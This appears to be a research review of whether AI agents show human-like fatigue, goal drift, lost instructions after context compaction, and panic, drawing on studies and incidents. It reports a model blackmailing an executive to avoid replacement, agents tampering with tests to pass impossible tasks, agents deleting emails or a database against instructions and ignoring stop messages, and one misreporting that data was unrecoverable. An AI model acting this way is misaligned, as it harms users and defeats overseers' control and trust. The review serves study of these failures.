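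The study also reports "meltdowns", in which an agent loses coherence and begins to loop or contradict itself. DeepSeek V3, one of the best models on long tasks, had the highest rate, at 19 percent of the longest tasks. But the detector flags a meltdown when the last five tool calls are highly varied, which means roughly four different tools in five calls. An agent making good progress might also use that many, and the detector would miss an agent stuck on one tool.

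*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) scored nine models on individual steps. In long runs, average accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. This looks more like fatigue, but the measure may count the same mistake many times. In one task, agents had to keep several account balances up to date, and a balance that is wrong at step 5 will probably still be wrong at step 30. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from a first error.

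The results of another of Mittal's tasks are harder to explain by a constant error rate. The agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool at each link to discover the next one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87 percent of chains with eight links. If its accuracy at each link were constant, it should have succeeded on about 76 percent of chains with sixteen links, which is 87 percent squared, but it succeeded on 13 percent. Something got worse between the eighth link and the sixteenth, though the experiment doesn't show what.

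*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined newer models, collecting more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 variants and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. The researchers measured a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it, so an agent's wasted steps would not count. As tasks got longer, planning errors and forgetting made up a larger share of the failures. In one database example, an agent deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data. Another language model assigned the causes of failure, and the researchers checked its judgments against those of human experts on only 40 runs. Bad plans, forgotten constraints and changes in the agent's goal need different remedies from a general decline in accuracy.

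### Where current agents stand

Most of the models in these experiments are well behind the frontier. METR tracks the frontier by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

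The hours in a time horizon are the time a human would need, and an agent may finish sooner. Like a rising success rate on whole tasks, a longer time horizon doesn't show whether agents make fewer errors per step, repair more of them or lose less accuracy late in a run. The growth in time horizons since 2019 does show that any decline during a run has not kept agents from completing longer and longer tasks.

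Everyday work may be harder for agents than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. That could produce the gap without fatigue, because unclear goals and missing information can make an agent fail on its first step.

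### The Fatigue Index

Another approach looks for signs of decline inside the model. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) defines a Fatigue Index that combines three signals calculated each time the model produces a token.

- Attention: how much weight the model's last layer gives to the original prompt. The penalty is 1 minus this weight, so it rises as the prompt loses influence.
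- Entropy: how uncertain the model is about the next token. There is no penalty between 3.8 and 5.0. Below that range the model is likely to repeat itself, and above it the output becomes erratic.
- Drift: how far the model's internal state has moved from its state at the end of the prompt, as a fraction of a fixed maximum.

Each penalty runs from 0 to 1, and the index is their weighted sum:

FI = 0.40 × attention + 0.35 × entropy + 0.25 × drift

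For example, if the prompt receives a tenth of the attention, entropy is half the lower limit and drift is half the maximum, the index is 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.66. The alarm switches on when the index rises to 0.50 and off when it falls to 0.40, so that small fluctuations don't keep switching it on and off.

Marwah and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.95 in their summary and about 0.98 in their detailed results. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad output, here one from the most repetitive quarter, scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give 0.5. Entropy alone already reached 0.954, as expected, since a model that repeats itself is usually very sure of its next word. Attention alone scored 0.307, worse than guessing, although it has the largest weight in the formula. Marwah and colleagues defend that weight by arguing that attention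 to the prompt reflects whether the model follows instructions, which this test didn't measure.

The index is therefore a good detector of repetitive text in small models. The experiments covered nine models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, with most of the work on OPT-2.7B. No output was longer than 120 tokens, which an agent may write before its first tool call. The timing is also unlike fatigue, since the index rose sharply within the first five tokens and then levelled off. Marwah and colleagues say they chose "fatigue" as an analogy and warn against taking it literally.

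### Agents that give tiredness as a reason

Some agents do write that they are tired. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. The agent had 20 steps, each standing for a minute, and at each step it wrote that it would either wait or eat the marshmallow. Some prompts gave it the role of a child, an adult or an elderly person, and some gave it a craving for sweets. In some versions, it could see what other agents had done.

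Across 84,540 runs of eight models, agents gave in 17.6 percent of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons the agents wrote just before they gave in, and checked a sample by hand.

| Reason given | All failures | Steps 0–5 | Steps 14–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse or craving | 37.4% | 42.6% | 16.0% |
| Costs and benefits | 34.4% | – | 42.4% |
| Fatigue or boredom | 10.6% | – | 19.7% |

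Fatigue was a much more common reason late in the run, but the failures themselves did not follow the pattern of fatigue. In 6.2 percent of all runs, the agent ate the marshmallow at the first opportunity, and these runs account for more than a third of all failures. After that, the risk was low for most models, although Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second peak near the end.

Imitation is the most natural explanation. Nothing in the experiment could have tired the agents, because a minute was only a number in the prompt. Their reasons for giving in also varied with the role they played. Agents playing children cited impulse in 53.8 percent of their failures, while agents playing elderly people mostly weighed costs and benefits. The odds of giving in at a given step were 8.65 times as high for agents playing children as for those playing adults. A model trained on people's descriptions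 of waiting can produce the reasons a child or a bored person would give, depending on the role.

Bogdanov and colleagues also think learned phrasing is the most likely cause, but note that the task limits which reasons make sense. For example, a complaint about a long wait isn't plausible in the first minute. One way to separate the two explanations would be to start an agent with an empty history and tell it that 17 minutes have passed. If it then complains of tiredness, the number in the prompt is enough to produce the words. A further test, which none of these studies tried, would be to tell an agent with an empty history that it has been working for twelve hours and see whether it makes more errors on a real task. If it did, the agent would be imitating tired behaviour as well as tired talk.

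### Rest and fresh contexts

By the four checks, self-conditioning is a look-alike of fatigue. Time on watch or lost sleep triggers fatigue in people, while a history of wrong answers triggered self-conditioning in the models. The behaviour matches only loosely. Both people and models make more errors later on, but people with a vigilance decrement miss rare signals, whereas the models got routine sums wrong. An agent with a clean context might do very well at Mackworth's watch task, though the person supervising it would still tire.

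The cause is arguably human. Text in which people have made several mistakes often contains more of them, so a model that learns to predict text may learn to expect mistakes to cluster. But this would apply equally to a careless writer who was wide awake, so it isn't evidence of inherited tiredness. Talk of tiredness in the marshmallow test is a better candidate for an inherited trait, though mainly the wording seems to come from people.

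The clearest difference between human tiredness and an agent's decline is the remedy. A tired person needs hours of sleep, but changing the text in an agent's context window restores its performance immediately. When Sinha and colleagues replaced a faulty history with a correct one, the largest models' accuracy at turn 100 was nearly perfect again.

Mittal's results appear to contradict this. Each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by about 36 percent when the agent had its full history, and by half when the history was shortened. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and that trimming the context is likely to backfire. The two findings are compatible if the effect of trimming depends on what is removed. Each step in the running-sum task requires only the latest total, but the agent in Mittal's tasks probably lost earlier work that it still depended on.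 A fresh context should therefore help only if a person or program carries over an accurate record of progress.

Khanal and colleagues gave ten models a scratchpad for their own notes, which the scaffold added to the prompt on every turn. The scratchpad didn't improve any model's long-task score, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's from 0.85 to 0.71.

Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long jobs into short ones and restarting the agent at each boundary, but did not test this. They estimate that it could lift DeepSeek V3 from 79.8 percent on the longest tasks towards the 92.9 percent it achieved on short ones. Restarting alone would not do that, because four short tasks in a row at 92.9 percent each give 0.929⁴, or about 74 percent, which is lower than the model managed in one go. If a reliable check followed each part and the agent could repeat a failed part once, with independent chances of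 success, the figure would rise to about 98 percent, so most of the benefit would come from the check.

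## Do agents lose sight of their instructions during long work?

Drift is a gradual change during a run in the goal an agent pursues or the instructions it follows. It differs from the decline in accuracy over long runs because a drifting agent can carry out every step correctly and still fail by working on the wrong thing. Detecting drift therefore requires comparing the agent's actions with its original instructions.

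People sometimes forget an intention, like the tanker driver who drove off with the hose attached. They can also drift from their instructions gradually, without forgetting them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle accident that killed seven astronauts in 1986. Under the design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints. When shuttles came back with damaged rings, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made it easier to accept damage the next time. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and stressed that the people involved believed they were following the rules.

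Agents can lose sight of their instructions in at least four ways. Later text can outweigh the instructions, the agent can imitate its own past actions, false statements can get into its notes, and a summary can leave out an instruction.

### Gemini plays Pokémon

In 2025 an independent developer, Joel Zhang, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue, a 1990s adventure game that takes many hours to finish. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes the set-up. The scaffold read the game's state from the console's memory, passed it to the model as text with a screenshot, and turned the model's choices into button presses. It replaced the record of recent actions with a summary every 100 turns and condensed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. A program filled in a map as the model explored. The model kept its own list of goals, and every 25 turns a second copy of Gemini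 read the same context and criticised the play.

The agent won the game, so it kept its overall aim through a very long run. But once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, even though the model accepts more than a million tokens. Google calls this observation anecdotal. Nobody varied the length of the history while keeping its content the same, so it is unclear whether the agent repeated itself because the history was long or because it contained so many past actions.

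In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini spent many hours looking for it. The error began as a habit slip, since the model had apparently mixed up the two versions in its training text. For the second run, the prompt included an instruction to play as a complete newcomer and ignore prior knowledge of the game, which seems to have prevented some of these errors.

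False beliefs about the game lasted because the agent wrote them into its goals and summaries, which Google calls "context poisoning". The agent then acts on the false entry and may copy it into the next summary, and the error can take a very long time to undo. In one example, the agent planned to walk in and out of a house, hoping a guard would move. The second copy of Gemini was meant to catch such errors but sometimes caused them.

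### Rival goals and past actions

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated stock market. An agent managed a portfolio for an invented firm, with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, which stood for a quarter, it received prices and news and could trade. Emails and articles argued for the opposite goal, but none ordered the agent to change. The score compares the share of available money that went into suitable stocks without this pressure, φ_b, with the share under pressure, φ_e:

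drift = φ_b − φ_e

If the share falls from 80 to 60 percent, drift is 0.2. A rise counts as zero.

Four models ran for 30 steps. When a plain prompt set profit as the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so the drift is hard to explain as a loss of skill. It nearly disappeared when the prompt added that profit was the "one and only goal" and that the agent should ignore emissions. Much of the drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a loose instruction, since a human fund manager who kept receiving such letters might also conclude that the job had changed.

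A harder version resembles the test of a delayed intention in people. The agent's instructions were to pursue profit first and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs with this switch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. The agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones.

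To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower, so distance from the instruction explains little. Next they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls, and the tools' responses, with random strings. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that agents imitate what they have already done. The evidence for a change of aim is weaker than it looks, because an agent that copies nonsense can't trade and gets the maximum drift score without adopting a rival goal. Most of the correlations were also not statistically significant.

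Newer models resist the original pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a stricter prompt and added versions in which the agent started from a misleading history.

| Situation | Kept to the goal | Drifted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps of pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o mini |
| Taking over after 30 steps in which GPT-4o mini had drifted | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly, the others to varying degrees |
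| Own history of seeking profit, then a new system prompt with the opposite goal | GPT and Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning |

So an agent that never drifts on its own may continue the drift of a weaker one. How often this happens depends on the task. In a similar emergency-room simulation, only Qwen3-235B still clearly drifted after taking over. The takeover test also used only a single GPT-4o mini history. In the hardest stock-market version, many models still identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

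Menon and colleagues also tested whether models follow the system prompt or a later user message that contradicts it. The two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user. Yet Gemini had switched reliably when the system prompt itself changed. How consistently a model follows the system prompt over the user is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will drift.

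Drift also depends on the content of the pressure. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily dropped constraints that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up security or privacy. Arike and colleagues found that emails appealing to helpfulness swayed agents more than emails that bluntly demanded a change. Developers train models to be helpful and careful, so some drift probably comes from models favouring what post-training rewarded.

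### Instructions lost in a summary

Before the context window fills up, most scaffolds replace the conversation with a model's summary of it, which developers call compaction.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete. Yue added, "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails. A screenshot shows Yue telling it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it keeps issuing commands. Yue had to run to the computer to halt it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account on a blog.

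The same arrangement had worked on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait. Sources differ on how much the agent deleted. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of emails, but in an AI-written summary, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. The lost instruction can't explain why the agent ignored the stop messages, which arrived after the compaction.

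*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment modelled on the case. An agent built on gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under the same instruction, and its context was compacted into a summary at 100,000 tokens. It then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that told it to go on but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries had lost the instruction (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries had kept it (8 percent).

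*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found almost the same split. Seven models worked under rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. None broke a rule that was still in view. After compaction replaced their earlier context with a summary, they broke the rules in 30 percent of runs. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. For five of the models, it was 38 percent when the summary left out the rule and zero when the summary included it.

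Chen also had models act on each other's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7 percent of runs after reading its own summaries, but in 53 percent after reading DeepSeek's. Its low rate therefore came mainly from how it summarised. Compaction did much less harm to general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, because models often refuse to do such things even without a rule. The most vulnerable rules are an organisation's own, which the model can't know from training.

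When an agent's context is compacted into a summary, rules can be lost even if the agent performs about as well as before. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long tasks and varied how early compaction began. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. But in one task, where agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth dropped 1.93. Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73, even though the models were explicitly asked to include constraints. Part of the increase between the first and tenth summaries may reflect which models compacted most often. The lost rules don't explain why agents cheated on this task, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

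Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include prohibitions. This explanation fits real coding sessions, where summaries lost 6 percent of users' statements about what to build, but 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it was building from its own files, but those files may not record a request to leave something alone.

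Overall, 81 percent of users' instructions survived in these sessions, whereas Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 percent. Their figure is probably too low for current coding agents, because it comes mostly from smaller models and they inserted the instructions into long, often unrelated conversations.

### Forgetting and normalization compared

Two of the agent failures have close human counterparts.

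| Check | Forgotten intention and lost rule | Normalization of deviance and imitation of past actions |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Different: interruption or delay in people, a full context window in agents | Partly the same: a series of earlier departures |
| Behaviour | Same: work continues without the step or rule | Similar: new departures follow old ones |
| Cause | Different: a cue can bring back a person's intention, but the rule is no longer in the agent's context | Probably different: people reason from past success, models continue a pattern |
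| Remedy | Partly the same: a written reminder | Partly the same: a judge who hasn't absorbed the history |

On this evidence, both agent failures are look-alikes, though the case is less clear for the second, drift. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes drift in terms close to Vaughan's, with the model treating distractions and conflicting goals in its context as the new "norm". In Arike and colleagues' simulation, agents that drifted received good news about the new strategy, much as NASA saw its shuttles return safely. But agents also imitated random strings, which had brought no success. A better test would give agents two histories with the same departures from their instructions, one followed by good results and the other by losses. If only the first led to further departures, the resemblance to the engineers Vaughan studied would be much stronger.

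Agents may still inherit from people the choice of what to put in a summary. People who hand over work also tend to focus on progress and next steps. In 1988 the day shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. According to the public inquiry, the night shift didn't know the valve was missing when it started the pump. The resulting leak led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. Models learned to summarise from human text and feedback, so they may have learned to leave out the same things, but none of these studies tested that.

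### Checklists, handovers and pinned rules

A checklist protects people from forgetting only if they use it. In 1987 an airline crew in Detroit skipped the taxi checklist and tried to take off without extending the flaps, and 156 people died. A scaffold can be more dependable because it can add a rule to the context after every compaction, whether or not the agent asks for it. When Chen pinned rules in this way, using about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero in all seven models. Rules in the system prompt did not need pinning because compaction left them intact.

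Reminding an agent of its instructions isn't always enough. In the inbox experiment, agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the instruction was repeated once after compaction. Some summaries had already changed the job to deleting promotional emails and spam, so the agent had both the reminder and a new task to follow.

Pinning also requires identifying the rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any standing instructions to a separate list, which captured more than 90 percent of them. Adding the list to the summary raised compliance from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent on questions with two possible answers.

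More safety rules survived when they were labelled before text was shortened than when they were restored afterwards, according to *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026). When a program cut the text to a tenth of its length, 2 percent of the rules survived. Searching for typical wording and putting the rules back afterwards raised this to 60 percent. The search missed many of the others because they were plain statements without a word like "must" or "never". Labelling the rules before shortening the text preserved all of them.

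External memory serves an agent as a handover note serves a person, and it works only if the contents are true and the agent uses them. Salle and colleagues saved the full conversation to a file and put its location in the summary, but this didn't improve scores. On a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. In the Pokémon runs, the map came from the game's own memory, while the false entries were in goals and summaries that a model had written. It is therefore better for a program to record the facts it can record directly than to leave them to the agent. The agent's own notes need to be checked against its actual environment, just as careful workers check the equipment when they take over a shift.

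For an instruction like Yue's, the scaffold could block every deletion until the user approves it. The rule would then hold even if the agent no longer had any record of it.

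## Do agents panic?

Panic at work is a hasty, poorly reasoned response to sudden danger or too little time. People who panic in an emergency can abandon a procedure they remember well. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026), fear narrows attention towards the threat, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action. This helps someone jump out of the way of a car, but not work out which of two engines has failed.

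In February 2015 a TransAsia Airways plane lost power in its right engine just after taking off from Taipei. It could have kept flying on the left engine, but within seconds the captain reduced power on that one, and the crew then shut it down. The captain noticed the error only moments before the plane crashed into a river, killing 43 of the 58 people on board. Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council concluded that the crew had not followed the procedure for confirming which engine had failed before touching either. Instructors had earlier noted that the captain was prone to nervousness.

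### Gemini's team in danger

Google used the term "agent panic" for a behaviour it noticed while Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon. When the agent's team was low on health or on power points (the remaining uses of its attacks), the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it had to heal the team or escape from the dungeon. Its reasoning also seemed to get worse. For stretches of play, it stopped using its pathfinder, a tool it relied on to plan routes. Viewers of the live stream saw this often enough to recognise it.

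Forgetting a familiar tool in a crisis looks like the skipped engine check, but the evidence is observational, and Google writes only that the panic "appears to correlate" with worse reasoning. A team is most likely to be weak deep in a difficult dungeon, where reasoning would be harder anyway. The agent may also have been imitating its own repeated sentences about healing. To separate these causes, someone could load the same saved game many times, with the same history but the team's health either full or nearly gone, and count how often the agent uses the pathfinder.

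### Finding an emotion inside a model

Even that test would show only what the agent did. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a four-step search for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5.

1. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud".
2. Claude wrote short stories in which characters experienced each emotion.
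3. The researchers fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.
4. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over the stories for all the other emotions.

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes the last step, which produces a list of numbers called an emotion vector. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged 5 and 2 in stories about desperation and 1 and 2 in the other stories. The "desperate" vector would be (4, 0), where the second number is 0 because the second activation has the same average in both groups of stories.

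Anthropic then ran three tests of whether the vectors track anything real. Across a large collection of documents, each vector was most active on passages that clearly involved its emotion. In the second test, the researchers changed only the dose of the painkiller Tylenol that a user reported taking. As the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active just before the model replied. The third test used 64 activities, ranging from appealing to repugnant, and the vectors predicted which of two activities the model would prefer.

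These checks show a correlation between the vectors and the situation. To find out whether a vector also changes behaviour, researchers use steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model is working:

steered activations = original activations + α × vector

A positive α strengthens the emotion concept and a negative one weakens it. Since the prompt stays the same, a consistent difference in behaviour must come from the added numbers. But a large α can damage the model, so a good experiment also tests whether the model's other abilities are intact.

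### Blackmail and impossible tests

In one scenario, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from the emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. The released model rarely does so.

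The "desperate" vector was active while the model read other people's desperate emails. Its activation rose sharply when the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports that steering towards desperation raised the blackmail rate to 72 percent and steering towards calm reduced it to zero. Goldenberg and Gross give the same figures, but attribute the 72 percent to the combined effect of more desperation and less calm.

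Moderate steering with the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. Anthropic suggests that this removed some hesitation, so not every unpleasant emotion makes the model more dangerous.

The second set of experiments used coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, Claude had to write a function that could sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when Claude considered a shortcut that worked only for the numbers in the tests, and fell once the tests passed. Steering Claude towards desperation increased this kind of cheating, and steering it towards calm reduced it.

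The model's written reasoning did not reliably show the vectors' effects. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated and its reasoning included outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but the reasoning sometimes seemed composed and methodical. A supervisor who looked only for signs of agitation in the text would have missed these cases.

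Anthropic does not claim that Claude feels anything. The emotion vectors are mostly local, meaning they represent the emotion relevant to the current text rather than a lasting mood. When Claude writes a story, for example, they represent the character's emotions. Repeated failure can still have a growing effect, because the failed attempts remain in the context.

### Replications since April 2026

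Anthropic studied one of its own models. Other researchers have since found similar vectors in open models, though their effects on behaviour vary widely.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found that, in the small models Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the main difference between emotion vectors matched the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. The second difference, between excited and quiet emotions, was much weaker and depended on which model had written the stories used in the study. This second result matters more here because panic is a highly excited state.

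Jeong used emotion vectors to steer nine models with up to 3 billion parameters. A separate program that classifies emotions in text detected the intended change in 37 of 40 cases. But the vectors for opposite emotions never pointed in opposite directions, and even those for "happy" and "sad" pointed partly the same way. This may be because Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text rather than for other emotions, which leaves in whatever all emotional writing has in common.

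The most informative replication, *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), deliberately avoided emotion words. It had three models write stories about 50 ordinary tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging code, going either well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The difference between the activations for the two kinds of story gave a "task badness" vector. The vector rose when a prompt reported more failed tests, up to about ten, but not when the prompt reported that the tests had taken longer.

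The main test used coding tasks that were impossible because their tests contradicted each other. The honest response was to report this, and cheating meant tampering with the tests. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose from 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the overall size of the activations over the ten turns before the model cheated, then fell to 0.8 percent after it had tampered with the tests. In runs without cheating, task badness barely changed. There was no fixed threshold for cheating, because 73 percent of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which the model cheated in other runs.

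The table shows how steering changed the rate of blackmail or cheating. The last three rows are also from Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, and the Gemma blackmail figures are from *Gemotions*, a small replication of Anthropic's scenario.

| Model and behaviour | Steering | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (early snapshot), blackmail | More desperation | 22% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (early snapshot), blackmail | More calm | 22% | 0% |
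| Gemma 4 31B, blackmail | More desperation | 86% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 31B, blackmail | More calm | 86% | 82% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, cheating | Less desperation | 97% | 64% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, cheating | Less task badness | 97% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 31B, cheating | Less task badness | 42% | 20% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tasks and the strength of steering differ. All the changes go in the expected direction, but the changes in Gemma's blackmail rate are too small to add much evidence.

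Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also split task badness into an emotional part and a remainder about the state of the task. Subtracting only the emotional part cut Qwen's cheating to 33 percent, compared with 70 percent when only the remainder was subtracted. The emotional part was a blend, closest to "desperate", "overwhelmed", "ashamed" and "frustrated", which resembles distress at doing badly more than sudden alarm.

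The steering was about ten times stronger than the natural rise before a hack, so task badness probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering. The pattern also differed between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was equally high in runs that failed honestly and runs that cheated, and adding more did not increase cheating.

### Calm agents that delete things

Even if desperation leads to cheating, a later Anthropic experiment contradicts the idea that calm is safer. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic examined coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. The researchers cut each session off just before the damage and had the model continue from there many times.

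Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it reason less before acting and take more destructive actions. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effects. Without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow higher activation of pleasant emotions and lower activation of unpleasant ones.

The two sets of results may be compatible if the harmful actions have different causes. An agent that cheats on an impossible test has no honest way to pass, and desperation makes it stop looking for one sooner. An agent that deletes the wrong files may expect the command to be harmless, in which case something like worry would make it check. The earlier finding that weakening "nervous" increased blackmail also suggests that some unpleasant emotions restrain harmful behavior.

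Fear makes people decide faster, but in Mythos Preview unpleasant emotions led to more deliberation, which weakens the comparison with human panic. Anthropic compares the effect to the way people ruminate when they are in a bad mood.

Mythos Preview showed signs of desperation when it kept failing. In one run, a tool it needed returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to work around the problem. Its "frustrated" vector peaked early, while its "desperate" vector rose gradually. In a code comment, the model called one of its attempts a "desperate hack". A person who tried the same broken tool hundreds of times would seem more obsessive than panicked.

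### Are these emotions at all?

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude responds to the emotional meaning of a situation. They deny that this amounts to a functional emotion, because emotions in people also reorganise thinking by narrowing attention, speeding up decisions and changing motivation. They point out that a language model performs the same fixed sequence of calculations for every token, whatever emotion the model is representing.

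That is true of a single token, but an agent can write more or fewer tokens before it acts. Steering changed how long Mythos Preview reasoned and how soon Qwen abandoned honest fixes, so it changed how quickly these agents made decisions. The criticism about attention is harder to answer because none of these experiments measured whether a desperate model takes less account of the rest of its context, as Google's story about the forgotten pathfinder would imply.

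Williams, a philosopher, raises a different objection, that the experiments do not distinguish a functional emotion from role-play or from a judgement that a situation is bad. Anthropic found that the model uses the same vectors for its own character, users and people in stories. An active "desperate" vector could therefore mean only that the model expects a character in this position to act desperately.

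This distinction is crucial for AI welfare. It matters less to someone whose agent is about to cheat, since an agent playing a desperate character can do the same damage. It still affects the choice of remedy, because changing the agent's role should help more if the cause is role-play.

### "I panicked"

Agents sometimes explain their own accidents in emotional terms. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives. According to screenshots Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told him that the data could not be restored, which was wrong.

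In November 2026 a Claude agent that was supposed to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent wrote, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." Panic and carelessness are very different causes in a person, and a manager would respond to them differently, but an agent's claim that it panicked or was careless is not good evidence of what went wrong.

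One reason is that the agent produces such a statement after the accident, as a likely continuation of a text that contains a record of the damage and usually an angry question. Like the talk of tiredness in the marshmallow test, the statement may only repeat what people write in such situations. Post-training may also encourage such statements by rewarding apologies that satisfy the user.

The agent also has limited knowledge of its own workings. Anthropic writes in the Mythos Preview system card that the model probably lacks reliable introspective access. In the steering experiments, desperation could increase cheating while the model's reasoning sounded calm, which is a reason to doubt what an agent says about its own state. Conversely, if relaxed agents are more likely to delete things, an agent that confesses to panic after a deletion may have been calm.

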